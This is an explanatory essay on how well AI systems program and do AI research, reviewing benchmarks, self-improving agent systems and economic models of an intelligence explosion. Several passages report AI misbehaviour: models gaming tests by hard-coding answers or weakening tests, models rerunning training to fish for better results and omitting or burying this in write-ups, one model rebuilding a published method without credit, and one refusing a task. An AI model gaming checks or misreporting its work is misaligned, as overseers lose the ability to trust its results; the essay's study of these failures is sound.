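When AI works alone on shared code, passing the tests is often not enough. SWE-bench, a well-known set of problems from real open-source projects, counts a problem as solved if the changed program passes the project's tests. Human maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed, because of poor quality or a failure to follow the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*. METR similarly found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

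Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a more recent test of whether a change is good enough to merge, meaning to add to the shared program. Maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria for each task, and a solution that fails an essential one scores zero. Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8 and Grok 4.7 at 28.6. Cognition sells an AI programming agent, Devin, and has no obvious reason to make such agents look bad, but it reports that models have difficulty working out what users want, respecting unwritten requirements and anticipating the long-term consequences of a change.

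A solution can earn part of the points, so a score of 45.5 per cent does not mean that maintainers would accept 45.5 per cent of the changes. The scores are also hard to compare with human ability, because maintainers often send back changes by competent people, particularly newcomers, and a professional's first draft might also fall well short of full marks. The evidence shows that the best models often fail to meet the standard of an established project, but it does not show how often a person equally unfamiliar with the project would fail.

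Long-term consequences are hard to test because they appear only when somebody changes the program again. Suppose using AI saves four hours on one change but leaves confusing code that adds ten minutes to each of the next 30 changes. Those changes take five extra hours in total, which is more than the AI saved, but a trial that ends when the first change passes its tests will record only the saving. A model that reads confusing code well might reduce the extra time, but only if it also makes the later changes.

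Models can also game the tests. A model that has to make a failing test pass can fix the fault, write code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer, or weaken the test itself. MirrorCode makes such cheating difficult by using hidden tests and separate systems, but an agent working on an ordinary project can usually read the tests and often edit them. METR has people and other models check suspicious successes for cheating. A company that wants the same protection has to do the same checks, which take up some of the time that AI saves.

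According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. This agrees with Hong's findings at Epoch AI, although her tasks were not limited to programming.

The human standard in these cases is often higher than that of a single expert. A change to a large program has to satisfy several maintainers, who together remember why earlier colleagues wrote the code as they did, which parts break easily and what users have complained about. Some of this knowledge is not in the code or the documentation, so a model that receives only those cannot learn it, however well it programs. A newly hired expert has the same problem for the first few months, but can ask colleagues and remember their answers. Developers can give a model access to old discussions and a record of its own past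 work, which may close part of the gap even if the model gets no better at writing code.

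## Whether better AI programmers build better AI

An AI model is software, but much of the work of making one is not programming. A system that beats the world's best programmers in a contest may therefore speed up only part of the work of building its successor.

### Where programming comes into AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases, following a classification from Epoch AI. The table lists them, with a rough judgment of what a better programmer could add to each.

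| Phase | Examples of the work | What a better programmer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to work on and where to spend resources | Little |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Better engineering plans |
| Build | Code and data sets | Most of the code, and programs that process data |
| Run | Training runs, tests of models, hardware | Fewer crashes and faster programs |
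| Analyse | Interpreting experiments and models | Tools for the analysis |
| Communicate | Reporting findings and decisions | Little |

Programming also cannot eliminate the time and money that data and computing power require. Specialists may have to write or grade training examples, and a company has to buy or rent its processors.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: three for writing code, four for running experiments, and three for choosing, designing and interpreting them. A system that wrote all the code instantly would cut the project to seven weeks, making it only about 1.4 times as fast. If the system also chose experiments so well that they needed half the running time, the project would take five weeks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI research as a whole, where the tasks that AI cannot yet do come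 to limit progress.

At OpenAI, AI agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure in January 2026. By August they were doing more work of every kind, including notably more technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of their output.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and learn from the results, separately from how well they program. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. Any difference between two models therefore comes from their choice of experiments, not from their code.

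The benchmark has eight tasks, including selecting training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use one NVIDIA H100 processor for up to 40 hours, within an overall limit of 120 hours. The researcher saw a score after each submission, but a hidden test determined the final result.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, but they were first paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. The best expert attempt on each task became the human standard.

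The main measure is how much computing time a model needs to match the expert. If an expert uses 40 hours to reach a score and the model uses 20 to reach the same score, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the expert's efficiency, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, so this figure covers the other seven. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

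A model can be 2.3 times as efficient as an expert without getting results that are 2.3 times as good. Suppose that each doubling of computing time adds one point to the score. A model that is twice as efficient will match the expert's final score halfway through and finish only one point ahead. This may be why the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

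The benchmark also favours models by giving them a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert's. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who could not.

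Jaffe and Sherburn then looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions. They had a model classify each one by whether it tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, modified a part or invented one. It classified none of them as inventions, and none of the experts' submissions either. Of the experts' submissions, 72 per cent combined known parts and only 8 per cent modified one. Inventing a part may be a poor strategy for someone with 40 hours of computing time.

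The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling real improvements from chance. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

Models are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments, which would let them skip some. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the task, a description of the experiment and earlier results. The best models' error is about halfway between that of a naive guess and the smallest error that random variation allows.

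TasteVal sets the problem in advance, so it does not test whether a model can choose one worth solving. Anthropic has a benchmark that comes closer to testing this, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers decided which proposal in each pair was better, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with them 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, at its highest setting, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard, because nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which ones lead to useful results.

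### Inventing a training method

Tuning and combining known methods can improve a model, but AI research has also depended on inventing new ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent a method as good as one people had recently published.

The human method was self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). SDPO uses both whether an attempt passed its check and text that explains any failure, such as an error message. The model re-evaluates its attempt with that text in its context, and training moves its original predictions towards the better-informed ones.

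Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each to find a training method that beat a strong existing one. Neither model had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for time, the figure was 15 per cent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

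Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. As Owen and Bye point out, people would have to check such work carefully, which reduces the value of delegating it.

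Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the published result, so the task was difficult even once they had the idea.

This test is demanding because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded. Most ideas researchers try for improving reinforcement learning presumably do worse than SDPO. Human experts with the same 3,000 hours and no knowledge of the paper might also fall well short, but Owen and Bye do not report how they would do. The result is good evidence that the models could not match a successful research team, but weaker evidence about how they compare with a typical one.

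### Carrying out a whole research project

SDPO's inventors had a score to improve, but many researchers must also decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model was built for.

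For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credits for processors. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Before the results were known, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

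When those hypotheses failed their first tests, which used small or artificial data sets, the agents quickly dropped them for less interesting ones. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

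Both agents had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft across fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right every time. The rejections are therefore weak evidence that AI can already judge research better than it can do it.

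Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is imminent. To check whether the choice of model and software had caused the mistakes, they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, though it found a realistic data set.

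### Why the results differ

| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's test | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress | A score after each experiment | A score to beat | None, except reviews |
| Human standard | Best of a few attempts with 40 hours of computing | A successful published method | A paper for a top conference |
| Best AI result | 2.3 times as efficient as the expert | 15% of the human gain | Both papers rejected |

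The choice of models explains little of the difference. Opus 4.8, which failed at both open-ended projects, was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts in TasteVal. Fable 5.1 was about 1.7 times as efficient as those experts but could not match SDPO, even though it had probably seen the paper. These efficiency figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a model can be close to experts at improving a score and still do poorly at research that requires more.

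Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may account for part of its poor result in Epoch AI's test. The result may therefore understate what Anthropic's researchers can get from the model. This caveat does not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The difference between the human standards matters more. An expert in TasteVal had at most 120 hours, while the researchers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had worked on their questions for months. A system could easily beat the TasteVal experts but not those researchers, even if both tests measured the same skill.

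A visible score also makes up for poor judgment, because a model can try many changes and keep whatever helps. Without a score, the model has to decide whether a failed experiment counts against the idea or only against how the model tested it, and Opus 4.8 did this badly. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a benchmark where agents have 12 hours to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target.

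How much this weakness holds back AI development depends on how much of the work can be clearly scored. Developers can measure how fast a model trains or how well it predicts text, and agents have already beaten people at speeding up the training of a small language model. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research instead. A score may also measure the wrong thing. In Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, for example, one of the agents' best methods brought no clear gain on a production model.

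### What AI companies report

AI companies have much more experience using models in research than outside testers do. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents in its research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

These figures measure how much the agents run, not what they achieve. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. OpenAI also recorded more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had grown too, so researchers would have run more experiments anyway.

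OpenAI came closer to measuring results by having an AI system classify whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But the figures exclude sessions with unclear outcomes, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

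None of these numbers compares researchers who use agents with similar researchers who don't, so they don't measure how much faster AI itself is improving. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than the individual measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time. People there still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to train larger models.

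Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that the company delegates a growing share of its development work to AI and that this speeds up the work, but that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor. Part of the paper's evidence is a rising success rate on open-ended programming sessions, as judged by a language model. This evidence is weak if, as METR found, models judge the work of equally strong systems too generously.

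Anthropic also estimates that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. People could still determine most of the outcome, because a few decisions may matter far more than the rest. Choosing which file to examine next commits almost no resources, while choosing which large model to train can commit a company to months of work.

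The Decoder's title refers to one of the few cases in which a company has described one model training another. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out post-training, the stage after pre-training, for a smaller model called Luna. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. Luna is cheaper and faster than Sol but not more capable, so Sol did not build something better than itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that no model in the family reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

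These reports are hard to compare across companies. Tadepalli notes that each developer publishes different statistics and that no agreed measure of research automation exists. Companies also choose which statistics to publish, and may prefer those that are rising.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Training a new model is expensive, so researchers who want a system to improve itself often let it change the software around the model instead. This software, called a harness or scaffold, includes the model's tools, memory and standing instructions, and it can make a large difference to how well the model performs. For example, a model that can search a big program and run its tests will usually fix more bugs than the same model without those tools.

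The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, starts with one programming agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, and that agent rewrites part of its own code. The new agent attempts tasks from SWE-bench and Polyglot, two programming benchmarks, and joins the archive if it still works. Because the archive keeps many lines of descent, an agent with a mediocre score can become the ancestor of a much better one. Scores rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot.

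The language model inside the agents never changed. Kirgis and colleagues point out that parts of the search process also stayed the same, and people supplied the benchmarks. The system therefore got better at using a model that somebody else had built. When its developers had the original agent make all the changes, scores rose less. This suggests that the later agents had become better at improving agents as well as at fixing bugs.

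An agent that programs better may still not build better agents. Work on a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that the agents with the highest scores did not always have the best descendants. The system therefore favours agents whose descendants score well. In the notation of takeoff points, a rise in an agent's own ability, G, did not reliably raise G′, the ability of the best agent it could produce.

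AIDE2, from 2026, applies the idea to research instead of ordinary programming. It revises the tools and instructions of a system that runs experiments automatically, and keeps the changes that score better on separate benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues count it among the cases where agents have beaten experts at a task with a fixed measure. But when they gave Claude Fable 5 the records of their own early trials and had it improve the software their research agents used, it made sweeping changes based on single runs, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems.

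Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improvement, separate the thing that gets better from whatever makes it better. They write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ).

Here Xₖ is the thing being changed in round k, such as a model or its harness, and Φₖ is the feedback, such as test results. Iₖ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes and evaluates changes, then selects and applies the ones to keep. X can improve for many rounds while the improver stays the same, as when a fixed training procedure keeps raising a model's score. Liu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems in which the improver gets better too.

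By this standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial case. The agents that propose changes are part of the improver, and they changed, but the rules for testing and selecting them were at least partly fixed. At AI companies, the improver is much larger. It includes the researchers, their agents, their processors and their ways of deciding what to try, so a better programming agent improves one part of it.

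To test whether an improver has become better, researchers can give the first and last agents in a line the same starting program, model and budget, and let each improve the program. Suppose the starting program scores 20. If both agents raise it to 35, the line has produced a better programmer but not a better improver. If the first agent raises it to 35 and the last to 45, the last agent is also better at improving programs. The agents' own scores could rise from 20 to 50 in either case.

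## Whether the gains keep up from one generation to the next

Being at a takeoff point guarantees only one improvement. A rapid rise also requires each improvement to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder. Several researchers have tried to work out whether this would happen.

### Gains that shrink

Chalmers gave an example of diminishing returns in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares this with a constant gain of 10 per cent and with gains that shrink more slowly, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. The human score is 100 in each case.

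| Generation | Constant gain | Gain halves each time | Gain shrinks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 100 | 1.4 million | 121.4 | 166.7 |

If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain is about 21 per cent. Every machine in the line is still at a takeoff point, but the proportionality thesis fails at the second step, because the first machine is 10 per cent better than its makers while the best machine it can build is only 5 per cent better than the best they could build.

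But diminishing returns do not always lead to a ceiling. When the gains shrink slowly, the scores eventually pass any level, although they take more than 600 generations to double.

### Chalmers's defence of proportionality

Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He expected a 10 per cent increase in abilities related to intelligence to bring all sorts of breakthroughs, and therefore a gain of well over 10 per cent in the next generation. As evidence, he compared Turing with an average person. He suggested that a relatively small difference in design ability was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

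Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet used up the easy ideas. He also doubts that the difference in design ability was small, since Turing's achievements are evidence that it was large. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. It isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything, so the example doesn't show design ability passing from one generation to the next.

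These objections seem right, but they undermine only Chalmers's evidence for his thesis. He needs the thesis to hold only for one type of AI system and a limited number of generations, though the Turing example is not evidence about the later ones. In the work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the highest-scoring agents did not always have the best descendants, which is a small counterexample to the claim that better systems are always better builders.

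Chalmers also considered that progress through small changes might stall at a system that every small change makes worse, even though a very different system would be better. He thought this unlikely to stop progress for long, because intelligent systems can vary in so many ways that there will usually be some way to keep improving them. Designers can also switch to a very different design that looks promising. AlphaZero's developers did something like this when they abandoned the hand-written rules that earlier chess programs had used to judge positions.

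### How research effort turns into progress

The proportionality thesis relates a maker's ability to that of its product. Economists usually ask instead how much research effort each further improvement takes, which has the advantage that they can study it using historical data.

Ord builds up the standard model from the equation for exponential growth,

dA/dt = kA,

where A is a measure of AI progress, dA/dt is how fast it is rising and k is a constant. Twice as much A means twice as much progress per year, so A keeps doubling in the same amount of time.

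In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that includes the researchers who do the work:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here L is the amount of research effort and δ is how productive it is. The exponent λ is at most one, and lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The exponent β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once A has quadrupled, the same number of researchers achieves only half the initial percentage growth per year. A field can then keep up its growth rate only by hiring more researchers.

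AI changes this because the product can join the workforce. Suppose that A measures efficiency, meaning how much research an AI system does with a given amount of computing power, and that AI does all the research. If C is the available computing power, then L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation and holding C constant gives

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β.

With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, r is 1.3, and each doubling of A takes 0.81 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, A becomes infinite after about 5.3 years, because infinitely many doublings fit into that time. With λ still at 0.8 but β at 1, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. If the first again takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half years. When r is 1, growth is exponential.

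The returns to research are the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In this model they equal λ/β, which is above one exactly when r is, but the two numbers otherwise differ. In the accelerating example, r is 1.3 and the returns to research are 1.6.

Growth with r above one can look undramatic until very late. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. If intelligence doubled every two years instead, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years.

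In this version of the model, as A rises, the same processors do the work of more and more researchers, but none of those researchers has to be any more intelligent. Ord points out that the model therefore does not describe an explosion of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was a better use of their time.

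### Why growth may never become infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, growth that is faster than exponential always becomes infinite at some date, but Ord found that this doesn't happen if dA/dt = A × log A. A then eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. He thinks this form is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another's work.

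The time each generation takes matters more. The equations assume that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next, but a new model can't help with research until its training is finished. If each generation takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end of the year, even if every gain is vastly larger than the one before.

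A can therefore rise vertically only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a limited period. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. If the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so the total time grows without limit. About 12,000 of these generations fit into the first ten years.

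Ord proved that A rises vertically exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If generation times shrink fast enough, a gain of one point per generation is enough. But in Chalmers's example, where the gains halve each time, A would level off at about 121 even if the machines completed infinitely many generations in a second.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a process in 1985 that meets both conditions. If computers that design faster computers take two years to double their own speed, they will need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so their speed will grow without limit within four years. But each new chip still needs a factory to be built. Ord thinks it very unlikely that any such process can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can redesign its own harness in seconds,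 while a better pre-training method takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. The fast processes change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves.

He considers it quite plausible that progress will be exponential while people do the research, then accelerate as AI shortens each generation. When generation times approached their minimum, progress would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, and it would finally level off as the systems approached some upper limit.

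This makes an explosion hard to recognize from measurements. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third would be alarming, but if the pattern continued, A would never become infinite. No finite record can show whether A will become infinite, because later changes in growth can make up for a slow start or cancel out a fast one.

Infinite growth may not be the most important threshold for the people living through these changes. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate, without changing the shape of the growth curve.

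### Two conditions for an explosion

The standard model treats research labour as interchangeable, so enough copies of a weak system can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of which must be done, and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them with a given amount of computing power. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds itself up without more computing hardware or human researchers, requires both to improve fast enough.

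Progress in AI efficiency can't make up for a lack of progress in capability, or vice versa. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but the work is held up by the tasks people still do. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same processors still support the same amount of labour, now spread over more tasks. That fixed workforce makes slower and slower progress as ideas get harder to find.

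To test whether recent progress meets these conditions, Tadepalli compared the growth of efficiency and capability with the growth of research effort. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, based on an average of four estimates, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Doubling cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of two needed to sustain the next doubling.

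Tadepalli measured capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Even with unlimited AI labour, a fixed number of people could support only so much research. The capability returns measure how fast this limit rises as AI takes over more of the work. They come to 3.45, which means the limit rises about 11-fold when cumulative research effort doubles.

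All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | Range of 95% of simulations | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs when both returns are above one, which happened in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence, which is poor. The central estimate for capability is also rather optimistic compared with the simulations' median of 2.01.

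Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast it is improving accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The four estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Earlier estimates of the returns to software research also vary widely, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

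The word "explosion" can also mislead near the threshold. If the lower of the two returns is 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the rate of progress by only about 5 per cent in the model's long run. That counts as an explosion because the acceleration never stops, but for a long time it would be hard to distinguish from steady growth. With returns of 2, each doubling of effort would double the rate of progress.

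### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission in Tadepalli's model is the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Processors in the model only run AI researchers, who never have to wait to test their ideas. The model also leaves out any limit from the computing power needed to train new AI systems.

Other simplifications could make an explosion seem less likely than it is. In the model, AI never takes over all of the research, although some forecasters expect that to happen within a few years. If AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, the model represents this only as doing the same task more efficiently, so it cannot capture an explosion driven by exceptional research judgment.

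Using METR's time horizon probably errs in the opposite direction. It assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But the best models can already do long programming tasks and still struggle to decide whether a failed experiment counts against an idea, which may take a good researcher only an hour. If models improve more slowly at such judgments than at METR's tasks, the true capability returns could be well below 3.45, and capability could be the weaker condition after all. Ord warns more generally that even an infinite time horizon would only mean that a model never fails at the sort of task METR uses.

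### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad doesn't deny that AI might improve quickly for a while, but he doubts that it would keep doing so until machines were many times as intelligent as people. He thinks anyone who predicts such sustained growth needs very strong evidence, because fast growth often slows. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

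He expects AI progress to slow mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He argues that replacing people with AI would not solve this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

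The growth models already include this effect through β, and they still allow an explosion if research effort grows fast enough to compensate. In one of Thorstad's own examples, research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry needed 18 times as much research effort to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The number of transistors rose about three-million-fold over the same period. If machines had done the research, and their output had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, research effort would have grown far more than 18-fold. In the growth model, the returns to research were about five.

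Thorstad would reject the assumption that output rises in proportion. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also notes that faster computers brought only linear gains in chess and weather prediction, although the chess result depends on the rating scale. His general point is a good one. If ideas get harder to find, an explosion is possible only if AI's contribution to research keeps growing fast enough, and nobody has measured whether it does over many generations. The assumption of proportional output is safest when efficiency improves, because a company that can run twice as many copies of a system has twice as much labour, even if the copies duplicate some of one another's work.

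Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If AI eliminates nine-tenths of the time a process takes and the rest stays as slow as before, the process is only ten times as fast. This is a strong argument against unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold increase in the speed of AI research would still be enormous. The limit also rises if AI takes over part of the remaining tenth. If it took over nine-tenths of that, the process could be a hundred times as fast as at the start.

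His other main concern is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, turn limits on power, memory and bandwidth into mathematical bounds on how fast AI can improve. One such limit is that erasing a bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 100-megawatt data centre can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁸ bits a second.

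Such limits rule out infinite growth in computing, but today's chips use far more energy than this minimum, so there may be a lot of room left for growth. Chalmers accepted that most feedback processes in nature run out of energy or some other resource. But he expected the available energy to last for many generations of machines more intelligent than people, and thought such machines would probably find new ways to use it. The practical limits Thorstad describes may apply much sooner, because power stations and factories take years to build. These limits affect a software explosion less, since by definition it needs no new hardware.

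### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

A software explosion would still need hardware for its experiments. A company with a million AI researchers and the same processors as before could have far more ideas than it could test.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above one, researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below one, a fixed supply of computing power limits progress however many researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as AI advanced. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could set one off without AI's help, which Whitfill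 and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Companies that respond strongly to a change in relative prices must be able to replace one input with the other fairly easily. On this basis, the elasticity is 2.58, and computing is not a severe bottleneck.

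But AI models also grew, and researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything about larger models. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models instead of raw computing power. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

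The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what researchers need computing power for. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing. They relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They acknowledge that this assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

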